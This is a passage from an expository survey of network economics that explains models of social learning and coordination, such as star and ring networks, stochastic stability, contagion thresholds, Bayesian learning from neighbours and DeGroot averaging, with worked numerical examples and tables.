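The proof compares stars with networks that have the same number of components, so it does not determine the best number of leaves. The case where φ goes to 0 is less interesting because if used links never recovered, each would carry news only once, and in the long run every network would have no weak links.

#### What the core needs

The core can be sparse. Since news crosses strong links at once, 900 people in a ring, with two strong neighbours each, learn as fast as 900 people in a clique, who all work with one another. But learning in the ring can survive a much stronger desire to match. Everyone in the clique has 899 strong neighbours, so τ must be at most 1/899 to guarantee that someone who hears the news will act on it. In the ring, τ can be as high as 1/2. At τ = 0.6, a person in the ring who hears from a leaf would lose 1.2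 in matching to gain 1, so she doesn't switch, and the news goes no further.

A star therefore helps people learn, but it does not help them overcome a strong wish to match. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results hold at τ = 0. In these results, matching payoffs do not improve adaptation.

### Which limit comes first

The second part of Theorem 4 says that a star's welfare approaches 1 if φ is far below λ, λ is far below γ, and the numbers of people and leaves both grow without limit while leaves become a vanishing share of the population. In the proof, γ grows like √m × λ, where m is the number of components, and φ shrinks like λ/m^(1/4). The core then hears from the leaves increasingly often, while each leaf hears from the core less and less. γ/λ can be large here, even though the advice about islands was to keep it moderate, because it only has to be small compared with the number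 of leaves.

The proof shows that a weak link will almost certainly become active in any given period, but only while some leaf disagrees with the core. It doesn't show that the disagreement lasts.

The chain from the proof of Proposition 1 can fill this gap, though the following argument is not in the paper. With a fixed number of people, p cannot shrink to 0 as ε does, because enough weak links can always become active in one period to bring everyone into agreement. In the formula for η, the term 2pλ/ε then grows without limit, so the share of time spent in disagreement goes to 0. When everyone agrees, they are right only half the time because mistakes are so rare. Welfare therefore goes to 1/2 in every finite network, including the star.

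The table gives the highest possible welfare for λ = 1, on the generous assumption that everyone is right whenever there is any disagreement.

| Rate of mistakes (ε) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The firm with 100 consultants belongs in the first column if its weak links need no rest. If we treat the number of consultants on each program as a random walk, disagreement lasts about ten periods on average, so p is about 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the firm spends less than 5 percent of its time in disagreement. The 92 percent calculated above applies only to that time, and overall welfare is at most 0.53. If γ grows with the square root of the number of leaves, p would fall to 0.01 with about 10,000 leaves and to 0.0001 with about 100 million.

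Rest periods reduce these numbers. Suppose only one consultant still disagrees with head office, because head office got its last news from her and the better program has since changed back. Without rest periods, her link must be the next to become active, which ends the disagreement. If her link is resting, she keeps her program for now, and head office can learn from her again if that program becomes the better one. Acemoglu and colleagues give much the same reason for including rest periods.

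For the star's welfare to approach 1, we have to fix ε and then let the number of leaves grow. If we fix the star and let ε shrink, its advantage disappears. The first part of Theorem 4 takes ε to 0 for a network of given size, so it ranks networks whose welfare levels all approach 1/2.

### If people care about the future

Theorem 5 is the result that agents who are not too patient won't try the other action just to learn from it. In the proof, an agent has no idea which action is better, and all her strong neighbours take the same action as she does. Trying the other action costs her at least τd_min in matching. The proof allows a generous 1 + τd_max for what she could gain at each later decision. If β is the weight she gives to a payoff one decision later, all the later decisions together have a weight of β/(1 − β). She therefore won't experiment if

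τd_min > (1 + τd_max) × β/(1 − β).

This gives the theorem's limit on β stated earlier, τd_min/(2 + τd_max), which is at most 1/3 when τ is at most 1/d_max. An agent with β = 1/3 cares half as much about her entire future as about her current decision.

The proof does not support the claim that the limit can be close to 1. Solving the inequality correctly gives a limit of τd_min/(1 + τd_min + τd_max), which is always below 1/2. The proof supports the theorem's version of the limit only when τd_min is at most 1.

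In the star, the leaves have no strong links, so d_min and the limit are both 0. The theorem therefore does not cover a star whose members care about the future at all. A leaf has no matching payoff to lose, and three periods after her last news she expects to lose only about 0.05 by trying the other action for one period, so a patient leaf might well try it. This would probably raise welfare, since the core would get fresh news, but the network's diversity would then no longer depend on mistakes and outdated habits.

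*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) studies forward-looking agents who do experiment and also learn from their neighbours' successes. The more they can learn from neighbours, the less they experiment. Welfare is highest in networks of intermediate density. This is another reason to avoid too many fast links, but here the problem is that people rely on one another to experiment.

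### How much depends on the special assumptions

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their general results would still hold if the clock could pick any weak link. That seems right for a star with many leaves on each action. If half the leaves differed from the core, useful news would come half as often. The claim is less clear when only 5 leaves in 100 differ, because useful news would then come a twentieth as often. The core would learn much more slowly, but the last few leaves that differ from it would also keep differing for longer. Acemoglu and colleagues do not work out the net effect.

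They also assume that a single look at someone else's payoff reveals which action is better. This follows from fixing the gap between the two payoffs at 1, which they describe as a simplification. Suppose instead that reports were right only three times in four, like Ben's tests. With λ = 1 and τ = 0, someone who was once certain would start acting on contrary reports after about 0.7 units of time, when her belief has fallen to 75 percent. Weak links could still carry useful news, but a wrong report could move a large core to the worse action as easily as a correct one could move it to the better action.

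The most important assumption is that nobody has a private source of information. Suppose that someone in a strong component learns from outside which action is better, at rate σ for the whole component. This has the same effect as a tremble, so the limit in Theorem 3 becomes 1/2 + (σ + ε)/(2(λ + σ + ε)). Without weak links, welfare is about 0.75 if outside news is as frequent as shocks, and about 0.95 if it is nine times as frequent. Theorem 3 therefore applies where people can learn about an alternative only by seeing someone use it, not where they can read a reliable review.

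Other models of a changing state do include private signals. In Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith's model (*Social Learning in a Changing World*, 1998), any run of people copying one another eventually ends because old information loses its value. Old information also loses value in the model with strong and weak links, but without private signals people have nothing better to act on, so they carry on as before. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) find that a society stays responsive only if some people regularly act on fresh information. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) find in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* that people keep up well with a changing state if their neighbours have sufficiently different kinds of signals.

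## Theory of matching without learning: local interaction

The star helps a firm because the better program keeps changing and people have to find out about it. In a second family of models, which economists call local interaction games, everyone knows the payoffs from both actions, and these payoffs never change. People only want to match their neighbours, and every link carries a payoff for matching. Each person sees what her neighbours do, but she learns nothing about the payoffs from it because she already knows them. The questions are which action people settle on and how long that takes.

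Suppose a link pays both people 3 if they both use a new program, 2 if they both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. The new program is payoff-dominant, and it is also risk-dominant because its adoption threshold, 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, is below one half. Everyone starts on the old program. In each period, everyone chooses her best response to her neighbours' choices in the previous period, and ties go to the new program. If nobody makes mistakes, everyone stays on the old program.

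### How mistakes select an action

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) add a small chance in every period that a person takes the wrong action. They assume uniform matching, where everyone interacts equally with everyone else, as in one large clique.

In a clique of 101 people, each person has 100 neighbours. If 40 people choose the new program by mistake in the same period, each of the other 61 sees 40 percent of her neighbours using it and switches. Soon everyone uses it. Going back to the old program takes 62 mistakes in one period, because people keep the new program as long as at least 40 of their neighbours use it.

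If each person errs independently with probability ε, the chance that 40 particular people err together is ε^40, and for 62 people, ε^62. As ε shrinks, ε^62 becomes negligible compared with ε^40. The population therefore leaves the old program far more easily than the new one, and in the long run it uses the new one almost all the time. At ε = 5 percent, it would spend roughly one period in 10^28 on the old program.

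In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) gets a similar result for players who know less. Different players meet in each round, and each responds to incomplete information about what earlier players did. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if players play it almost all the time when mistakes are very rare.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, mistakes never coincide, so they can't dislodge an action that nobody is willing to abandon first.

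The risk-dominant action wins, even if another action would give everyone a higher payoff. In Skyrms's stag hunt, stag has a threshold of 3/4. If 101 hunters all hunt hare, 76 of them must hunt stag by mistake in the same period before they all change to stag, but only 26 have to hunt hare by mistake for them to change back. In the long run they almost always hunt hare and earn 3 from each link, although they could earn 4 if they all hunted stag.

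According to *Building Stable Conventions*, universal use of the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on every network, not just the clique, if all mistakes are equally likely. But it may not be the only stable outcome. If everyone else is linked only to one person in the centre, they all copy her, so her mistakes can move the whole population in either direction, and neither action disappears in the long run.

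Which state is selected depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that any stable state can be selected if the mistake rates are chosen suitably. In the clique of 101, suppose that people on the new program err with probability ε and people on the old one with probability ε². The clique then leaves the old program with a probability on the order of ε^80 and the new one with a probability on the order of ε^62, so the old program is selected.

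### A circle and a crowd

The long run can be too far away to matter. If everyone in the clique errs 5 percent of the time, 40 of them will err together about once in 10^25 periods. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison 1993) compared this kind of population with one in which people interact only with their neighbors on a circle.

Suppose the 101 people sit in a circle and each is linked to the two people beside them. One adopting neighbour is half of a person's neighbours, which is more than 0.4, so one is enough for that person to adopt. If two adjacent people choose the new program by mistake, each keeps it because the other has it, and the people on either side of them adopt it in the next period. The group grows by two per period and covers the circle in 50 periods. A later mistake inside the group has little effect, since anyone with an adopting neighbour returns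 to the new program.

With more neighbours, the group that starts the spread has to be larger. If each person is linked to the five people on each side, she needs four adopters among her ten neighbours. Five adopters in a row are enough, because each has the other four as neighbours. On each side of the group, the nearest person has five adopting neighbours and the next has four, so both join in the following period.

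| Network of 101 people | Mistakes in one period that start the spread | Average wait for them if everyone errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One clique | 40, by anyone | About 10^25 periods |
| Circle, one neighbour on each side | 2, by adjacent people | About 5 periods |
| Circle, five neighbours on each side | 5, by adjacent people | About 33,000 periods |

In a population ten times as large, the clique would need about 400 simultaneous mistakes to switch, but the circles would still need only two or five. The circles would also switch sooner than in the smaller population, because the spread could start in more places. Ellison concludes that history largely determines what a large population does under uniform matching, whereas long-run forces may determine the outcome when people interact with only a few neighbours.

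The new program can take over quickly without spreading from one group to another. Suppose 100 people belong to 20 separate cliques of five. Two mistakes in the same period convert a clique to the new program, and four convert it back. At a 5 percent error rate, a clique switches to the new program after about 44 periods on average and keeps it for tens of thousands of periods. Morris credits Young with the general result that the risk-dominant action takes over quickly if everyone belongs to some small close-knit group, even if the groups have no links to each other.

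### Spread by best responses alone

Morris mostly studies dynamics without mistakes. A finite group in an infinite population starts with the new action, and everyone then plays best responses. The network's contagion threshold is the highest adoption threshold at which the action can spread from some finite group to everyone.

| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
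| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonal links | 8 | 3/8 |
| Square grid with links to everyone up to two rows and two columns away | 24 | 5/12 |
| Line of four-person teams, with each person linked to one person in each adjacent team | 5 | 1/5 |

A program with a threshold of 0.4 can spread along the line and on the grid with 24 neighbours, but not on the other three networks. On the ordinary grid, people adopt only if at least two neighbours have. Someone next to the flat side of a block of adopters has only one adopting neighbour, so the block fills out to a rectangle and stops growing.

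No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. To prove this, Morris counts the border links, which join people who have adopted to people who have not. Suppose an action has a threshold above 1/2 and someone with five neighbours adopts it. At least three of her neighbours have already adopted, so at least three border links disappear and at most two new ones appear. Every adoption therefore reduces the number of border links by at least one. A finite starting group has a finite number of border links, so if the action spread to everyone, they would run out while infinitely many people had yet to adopt. This is impossible because the network is connected, so some link must still join the two groups.

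The same count gives a limit on spread in finite networks. If the starting group has 30 links to outsiders, an action with a threshold above 1/2 can spread to at most 30 more people. Only a risk-dominant action can spread without limit from a small starting group.

Cohesive groups stop an action from spreading. At a threshold of 0.4, a group that has not adopted the action never will if every member has more than 60 percent of her neighbours inside the group. Morris also proves the converse for infinite populations, where cohesive groups of this kind always exist if the action can't spread from any finite group.

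#### A worked example

Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev all work with one another. Ann also works with Nia, the last in a chain of freelancers that goes from Kim to Lou to Max to Nia. All links have the payoffs of 3 and 2, so the threshold is 0.4. Kim and Lou start on the new program and everyone else starts on the old one.

Max has two neighbours, Lou and Nia. Lou has adopted, so Max does too, and then so does Nia. One of Ann's four neighbours, or 25 percent, has now adopted, so Ann stays on the old program. The spread ends there because her team is cohesive. Ann has 75 percent of her neighbours inside the team, and the other members have all of theirs inside it.

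Suppose Ann starts working with Kim as well. Two of her five neighbours have now adopted, which is exactly 40 percent, so she switches. Ben, Cara and Dev do not, because Ann is only one of three neighbours for each of them. They form a smaller cohesive group, with two thirds of each member's neighbours inside it.

The extra link still makes the team easier to convert. If Ben uses the new program by mistake for one period, Cara and Dev each see two adopters among their three neighbours and switch, and Ben soon switches permanently too. Without the link between Ann and Kim, a single mistake by Ben would die out.

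#### Mixing local and long links

Morris also uses the terms strong and weak links, but in his model both kinds give the same matching payoff and neither carries information. The only difference is the one Granovetter described, that strong links mostly stay within one circle of people and weak links lead out of it.

These patterns produce very different distances between people. If each American had 500 acquaintances, and nobody's acquaintances overlapped with anyone else's, a person could reach 125 million people in three steps. If the 200 million Americans of the 1960s had instead stood in a circle, each knowing the 250 people on either side, the median distance between two of them would have been 200,000 steps.

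Morris shows that an action spreads most easily when the number of people within reach grows slowly and the network is fairly uniform, in which case the contagion threshold is close to 1/2. Some long links need not lower the threshold much. Suppose everyone on a line is linked to the 50 people on each side and, through a hierarchy, to one superior and three subordinates. The hierarchy makes the number of people within reach grow exponentially, but the contagion threshold is still at least 50/104, or about 0.48, because nearly all of each person's links are local.

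Where an action cannot spread to everyone, two actions can coexist. On the ordinary grid, they can do so at any threshold from 1/4 to 3/4. This depends on having few initial adopters and no mistakes. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that if a small random fraction of people across the whole grid start with the risk-dominant action, it will take over at any threshold below 1/2.

### Why long links slow things down

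Mistakes can also restart the spread of an action that has stalled, as Montanari and Saberi (2008) describe for the grid in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*. When a rectangle of adopters has stopped growing, someone next to one of its sides may adopt by mistake. The people beside her along that side then have two adopting neighbours each, so they adopt too, and this continues along the side until the rectangle has gained a whole row. Mistakes can also shrink a rectangle, but a large enough one tends to grow.

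Montanari and Saberi ask which networks allow this. They mainly study a noisy best response in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff. A parameter β measures how reliably people choose the better action, so mistakes disappear as β grows.

They measure how hard it is for the new action to get started by counting the links between a group of adopters and everyone else, then subtracting a bonus for each member. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the bonus is one fifth of the member's degree. As long as this total rises when people join, the group can grow only through mistakes. Once the total falls, best responses favour further growth. The highest total along the easiest route to full adoption is a barrier they call the tilted cutwidth. They also calculate the barriers when only part of the population still has to adopt, and Γ is the highest of them all.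 As mistakes become rare, the time until everyone has adopted, from the worst starting point, grows roughly like e^(2βΓ).

Two networks in which everyone has four neighbours show how much the pattern of links matters. In the first, people stand in a circle and are linked to the nearest two people on each side. A block of ten adopters has only 6 border links and a bonus of 10 × 0.8 = 8, so its total is 6 − 8 = −2. For a circle of any size, the total peaks at 4.4, when there are two adopters.

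The second network has random links. Ten adopters who are close together have hardly any links to each other beyond the nine that connect them, so they have about 22 border links. Their total is 22 − 8 = 14, and each new member raises it by about 1.2 until the group is a sizeable share of the population.

Montanari and Saberi prove the general version of this contrast:

- If people have positions in a space with a fixed number of dimensions and links only to others nearby, the barrier stays bounded however many people there are.
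- If everyone has k random links, the barrier grows in proportion to the population, so the waiting time grows exponentially. This holds whenever one adopting neighbour out of k is not enough to make someone adopt.
- If people on a grid also have random links, the result depends on how quickly such links become rarer with distance. When many are long, the network is as slow as a fully random one. When most are short, the action spreads much as it does on a grid, but small, tightly linked pockets can hold out at the end.

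One contact is enough to pass on a virus, so a long link can start an outbreak somewhere new. But if a long link connects an adopter to someone whose three other neighbours have not adopted, only a quarter of her neighbours have adopted, and at a threshold of 0.4 she does not. A short link is more useful for spreading adoption because it tends to lead to someone who already has other adopting neighbours.

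These results also show that the speed of convergence depends on more than how many neighbours each person has, contrary to a natural reading of Ellison's comparison. The circle and the random network above have the same number of neighbours per person, but convergence is fast on the circle and slow on the random network.

### When spread is fast on any network

Montanari and Saberi let mistakes become arbitrarily rare. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) questions whether clustered networks keep their advantage when mistakes are more common. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2012, revised 2014), Kreindler and Young hold the amount of noise fixed and find conditions under which an innovation spreads quickly on every network.

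In their model too, all links carry matching payoffs and no information. Matching on the old action pays 1 and matching on the new one pays 1 + α, so α is the relative gain from the innovation. It is 0.5 for payoffs of 3 and 2. If a share x of someone's neighbours have adopted, she adopts with probability

1/(1 + e^(β(1 − (2 + α)x))).

This probability is 1/(1 + e^β) when no one has adopted, which is the initial error rate. It rises smoothly with x, whereas in the earlier comparison of the circle and the clique, people erred 5 percent of the time no matter how close the choice was.

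If an innovation is twice as good as the old action (α = 1), the adoption threshold is 1/3. With an initial error rate of 10 percent, a person adopts with a probability of 29 percent when 20 percent of her neighbours have adopted, even though her best response is still the old action. In a large clique, adoption would therefore keep rising from 20 percent, without a third of the population having to err at once.

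Kreindler and Young prove that spread is fast on networks where everyone has the same degree, if α is above 0.83 and the initial error rate is at least 5 percent. Spread is fast when the expected time until half the population has adopted stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the size or shape of the network.

The proof uses the average change in the share of adopters. For a given share, the least favourable arrangement is one in which some people have only adopting neighbours and the rest have few adopting neighbours. If the expected share rises even in this arrangement, it rises in every arrangement, and the share can't take long to reach one half.

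A second theorem covers networks where people have different numbers of links, as long as everyone has at least one. With an initial error rate of 5 percent, the expected wait is less than 80 revisions per person if the innovation is 150 percent better, and at most 55 if it is 200 percent better. With an initial error rate of 10 percent, an innovation that is twice as good should take less than seven months if people reconsider once a week.

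This theorem weights adopters by their degree, which can make "half" misleading. In a star, the person in the centre has half of the total degree, so the weighted share reaches one half even when she is the only adopter. In *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) later proved a bound on the time until a given proportion of the population has adopted, again independent of the network's structure.

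Kreindler and Young's result is consistent with Montanari and Saberi's, which applies as the noise vanishes and measures the time until everyone adopts. A few pockets that adopt slowly can therefore dominate Montanari and Saberi's result. For the program with a threshold of 0.4 and an initial error rate of 5 percent, Kreindler and Young's formula implies that adoption in a large clique stalls at about 10 percent. It takes off only if it reaches about 25 percent by chance, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the clique grows. At an error rate slightly above 7 percent, the stall disappears and the guarantee covers every network. Kreindler and Young add that local clustering can make adoption spread faster than their worst-case bound.

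The guarantee therefore depends on how people make mistakes. It holds for a wide range of smooth responses, including those of people who never err but whose payoffs vary randomly from one period to the next. It does not extend to people who err at the same low rate whatever is at stake, like those in the clique that waits 10^25 periods.

### Fast convergence to the worse action

A network that speeds up convergence can leave people worse off. Suppose 101 hunters all hunt stag, and each errs 5 percent of the time. If they form one clique, the rest switch to hare only after 26 hunters hunt hare by mistake in the same period, which happens about once in 300 billion periods. On a circle with one neighbour on each side, two adjacent mistakes are enough for hare hunting to spread. Within a few dozen periods, nearly everyone hunts hare and earns 3 per link instead of the 4 they earned from hunting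 stag.

People can also converge while being wrong about the state of the world, and Acemoglu and colleagues measured welfare by whether people were right about it. Suppose the two programs swap payoffs after everyone on the circle has adopted the new one, so that the old program is now risk-dominant. If everyone knows about the swap, the old program spreads back around the circle as quickly as the new one did. If nobody knows, people keep choosing best responses to the old payoffs, and anyone who switches back to the old program by mistake will see the switch as an error and reverse it, even though that program is now better.

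## Theory of learning without matching: information from neighbours

In local interaction games, people know the payoffs and care only about matching. In a third family of models, people have to learn the payoffs, and a neighbour's choice has no effect on anyone else's payoff, so τ is 0 and links carry only information. People still tend to end up choosing alike, because they learn from the same evidence. How well they choose depends on what they can see of their neighbours and on where new information comes from.

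### Seeing neighbours' results

In *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998), the better action never changes. Agents choose repeatedly, and each sees her neighbours' actions and results as well as her own. These results are the only source of new information, so an action that nobody takes yields none. Agents update their beliefs about the actions by Bayes' rule and pick the one with the highest expected immediate payoff. But they are not fully Bayesian, because they ignore what a neighbour's choice reveals about evidence they haven't seen.

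Bala and Goyal prove that everyone in a connected society gets the same payoff in the long run. If the actions have different payoffs, everyone therefore ends up choosing the same action.

The proof uses an imitation argument. Suppose Ann observes Ben, and Ben keeps using the new program. Both of them eventually learn from his results how good it is. Ann also keeps using some program, so she learns how good that one is too. If it were worse than Ben's, she would switch. Ann therefore does at least as well as Ben in the long run, Ben does at least as well as anyone he observes, and so on along any path of links. In a connected society, paths run from everyone to everyone else, so everyone does equally well in the long run.

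They may all be doing equally badly, though. Suppose everyone knows that the old program works on half of all days, while the new one works on either 60 or 40 percent of days. Each success with the new program multiplies a person's odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Using the old program gives no information about the new one. If everyone has enough bad days with the new program at the start, they all give it up and never get the evidence that could change their minds. There is always some chance of this in a finite society.

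#### A group that everyone watches

It can happen in an infinite society too. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996), an earlier version of the article, has an example in which people stand on an endless line. Each observes the two people beside her and the same five people, called the Royal Family.

Suppose the new program is better and everyone starts out 55 to 65 percent confident that it is, so they all try it. There is a 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, chance that it fails for all five members of the Royal Family on the first day. If it does, everyone sees five failures and at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours'. The surplus of at least two failures divides each person's odds by at least 2.25, which lowers even the most confident people from 65 percent to 45 percent. Everyone then returns to the old program permanently. Infinitely many people succeeded with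 the new program on the first day, but this doesn't prevent the outcome because only a few people observed each success.

Without the Royal Family, the society is certain to learn that the new program is better. When a program works on 60 percent of days, the chance that its failures never outnumber its successes is 1/3. The chance that this holds for each of a person and her two neighbours is 1/27, and then she never gives up the new program. One such person is enough, because the imitation argument implies that everyone else ends up with the same payoff as her.

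Every third person on the line relies on a separate set of results. Bala and Goyal call such people locally independent. In a ring of 300 people, 100 are locally independent, so the chance that all 100 give up is at most (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. The chance is zero on an infinite line.

Adding links can therefore make a society worse off, even though each link only adds information. The Royal Family does no lasting harm if people's initial beliefs vary enough that some are almost certain of the truth.

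Two groups can settle on different actions only if the actions are equally good. In one of Bala and Goyal's examples, such a split is more likely to last if people at the boundary have more links to their own side. These groups resemble Morris's cohesive groups, but here the links within a group matter because they supply evidence about the action the group already takes.

### Seeing only neighbours' choices

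People can often see what their neighbours choose but not how those choices turn out. Gale and Kariv (2003), in *Bayesian learning in social networks*, study Bayesian agents in this position. Each agent starts with private information and afterwards learns only from neighbours' choices. If the network is suitably connected, all agents choose the same action after a finite time, though their beliefs may differ.

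The imitation argument needs a small change. Ann can't see Ben's results, but she can copy his choice, so on average she does at least as well as he does. If Ben can also copy Ann, they can keep choosing differently only if both are indifferent between the two choices.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each run one test of the new program. Each test is equally likely to be thorough (right nine times in ten) or quick (right six times in ten), and only the person who ran it knows which it was. Ann's test is thorough and Ben's is quick. Both tests favour the new program, so Ann and Ben both choose it.

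Each then sees the other's choice. Neither knows how thorough the other's test was, so each treats the other's choice as right three times in four, which multiplies their own odds by 3. Ann's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96 percent, and Ben's rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, or 82 percent. They learn nothing more after that, because each would keep the new program whichever kind of test they had run. Their beliefs therefore stay different, although their choices agree from the start. There is a 1 in 16 chance that both tests are wrong, in which case Ann and Ben agree on the worse program forever.

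Whether people learn to choose correctly depends largely on how strong their private evidence can be. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) studies people who observe some of those who chose before them. If private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, later people become almost certain to choose correctly in nearly any reasonable network. If its strength is limited, this doesn't happen in most networks. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show that when private evidence has limited strength, a royal family can prevent learning among forward-looking Bayesian agents too.

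### Averaging opinions

Working out what every choice reveals is hard, so people may use a simpler rule. In the DeGroot model, each person starts with an estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' latest estimates. No new information enters after the initial estimates.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are estimating how many hours a month a new program would save. Ann gives half the weight to her own estimate and a quarter each to Ben's and Cara's. Ben and Cara each give half to their own estimate and half to Ann's.

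| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| After one round | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| After two rounds | 9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| After three rounds | 9 | 8.75 | 9.25 |

The estimates converge to 9, although the average of the initial estimates is 8. Ann's estimate counts for more because both of the others listen to her. A person's influence is the weight of her initial estimate in the final consensus. It equals the sum of each listener's influence times the weight that listener gives her, counting her as one of her own listeners. Ann's influence is 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, so the consensus is 12/2 + 4/4 + 8/4 = 9.

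The rule counts some evidence more than once. In the second round, Ben gives half the weight to Ann's new estimate, a quarter of which came from him. Averaging also does not always lead to agreement. If Ann and Ben each adopted the other's estimate completely, they would swap estimates forever.

Golub and Jackson (2010) show in *Naive Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that such a rule brings a large society to the truth if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero as the society grows. Suppose Ann has 999 colleagues instead of two. Each still gives half her weight to Ann and half to herself, while Ann keeps half her weight on herself and divides the rest equally among them. Ann's influence is still 1/2, so half of her initial error remains in the consensus, however accurate the others are on average. If all 1,000 gave everyone equal weight, their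 independent errors would almost cancel out.

Ann, like the Royal Family, does harm because too many people rely on her. Averaging can work very well when nobody is so prominent. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, note that people with enough observations can learn a fixed state precisely by using simple rules like this, without accounting for the overlap between their neighbours' opinions.

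### A speed limit for networks of any size

In the models so far, people get private information only at the start or from the actions people take. In *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021), every agent gets a new private signal in every period, whatever she does. She also sees her neighbours' past actions, but not their signals or payoffs. The state is fixed, so everyone eventually learns it, and the question is how fast.

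Suppose each signal is right nine times in ten. For someone learning alone, each new signal eventually reduces the probability of a mistake to about 60 percent of what it was. If n people share all their signals, each period eventually reduces it to about 0.6ⁿ of what it was, so ten people cut it by a factor of about 165 each period. A thousand people sharing signals would learn a hundred times as fast as ten.

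But if people see only actions, the probability of a mistake cannot keep falling by more than a factor of 81 per period in the long run, whatever the size or shape of the network. This limit is the square of 9, the odds that one signal provides. A thousand people who watch their neighbours' actions therefore learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and at least 99 percent of their private information is lost.

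The proof begins by noting that anyone can copy a neighbour's last action, so in the long run she learns at least as fast as that neighbour. If information can pass from each person to every other, everyone must learn at the same speed.

Huang and colleagues then divide each agent's evidence into a social part, which an outsider could infer from her actions and her neighbours' actions, and a private part, which is whatever her signals add to that. After t periods, her signals can shift the odds by a factor of at most 9ᵗ. The outsider can already infer something about those signals from her past actions, and correcting for this can add at most another factor of 9ᵗ. So the private part can shift the odds by a factor of at most 81ᵗ.

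Now suppose mistakes became rarer by more than a factor of 81 per period. The social evidence from actions would eventually outweigh anything an agent's own signals could show. Everyone would then ignore their own signals, so their actions would no longer reveal anything about those signals. The social evidence would stop improving, which contradicts the assumption that mistakes keep becoming rarer that fast.

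The limit is the same for patient agents. A patient agent might at first choose an action she thinks is worse to get her neighbours to reveal more, but she stops doing so once she is confident enough. The limit also holds however often neighbours meet, for example if one pair meets every day, another every Sunday and a third on a random day of each week. Mixing strong and weak links therefore cannot raise the limit if the links carry only information about actions.

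One-way observation can let some people learn faster than the limit. Suppose one person watches everyone else, and the others watch nobody. Their actions are independent evidence, so her speed of learning grows in proportion to their number. The others learn only as fast as they would alone. In every finite network, at least one person is subject to the limit.

The theorem concerns the long run, but the loss can appear early. Huang and colleagues calculate that short-sighted people on a line, who each observe the person on either side, are less accurate in each of the first ten periods than five people who share their signals. Nobody has proved that even two short-sighted people who observe each other learn faster in the long run than one person alone.

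### When old evidence goes out of date

If the better action can change, people also have to notice when what they learned is no longer true. In Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith's model, people choose one after another. Each person sees all earlier choices and gets one private signal about which action is currently better. People may end up in a cascade, in which everyone copies earlier choices regardless of their own signals.

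Suppose signals are right three times in four, and there is a 5 percent chance that the better program changes before each new choice. The first two people choose the new program. The second would have chosen the old one if her signal had favoured it, so both choices are informative, and an observer is now 89 percent confident that the new program is better. The third person starts with 85 percent confidence because the better program may have changed since the second choice. She would follow a signal for the old program only if her confidence were below 75 percent, so she chooses the new program whatever her signal.

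Her choice tells the next person nothing, and confidence keeps fading.

| Person | Confidence in the new program before her own signal | Does her signal affect her choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 85% | No |
| Fourth | 81% | No |
| Fifth | 78% | No |
| Sixth | 75.4% | No |
| Seventh | 73% | Yes |

The cascade would have lasted forever if the state were fixed. Here it ends with the seventh person, though another can start soon afterwards. Lévy and colleagues, describing this model, say that cascades are certain to arise if the state changes rarely enough. In the example, they can arise only if the chance of a change is below about 19 percent. Above that, earlier choices go out of date too quickly to outweigh a signal.

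#### Telling new information from old

In Dasaratha and colleagues' model, the state is a number that drifts over time, such as the going wage in a trade. Everyone gets a private signal of the current state in every period. People also see their neighbours' past estimates, but these mix recent information with older information, and the two are difficult to separate.

They illustrate this with many media outlets that learn the exact state one period late. Suppose the state is a wage, which was 10 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, each outlet knows Monday's wage, has a noisy signal of Tuesday's, and publishes a weighted average of the two. On Wednesday, a reader with no signal of her own tries to work out Tuesday's wage.

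If all the outlets have equally good signals and put half the weight on them and half on Monday's wage, their average is 11. Averaging removes the noise in the signals but not the effect of Monday's wage, so however many outlets the reader follows, she can't tell whether the wage rose from 10 to 12 or stayed at 11.

Now suppose half of the outlets have better signals and give them a weight of 3/4, while the other half give theirs a weight of 1/4. The first group's average is 11.5 and the second's is 10.5. A reader who knows the weights can tell that the gap of 1 is half of the change since Monday, so the wage rose by 2. The first group's average is below Tuesday's wage by a quarter of that change, or 0.5, so Tuesday's wage is 12.

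This amounts to multiplying the first average by 1.5 and subtracting half of the second. The reader gives the less informed outlets a negative weight because their estimates help her remove the old information. Someone who takes an ordinary average can't get above 11.5. Averaging rules that work well when the state is fixed are therefore much less efficient when it changes.

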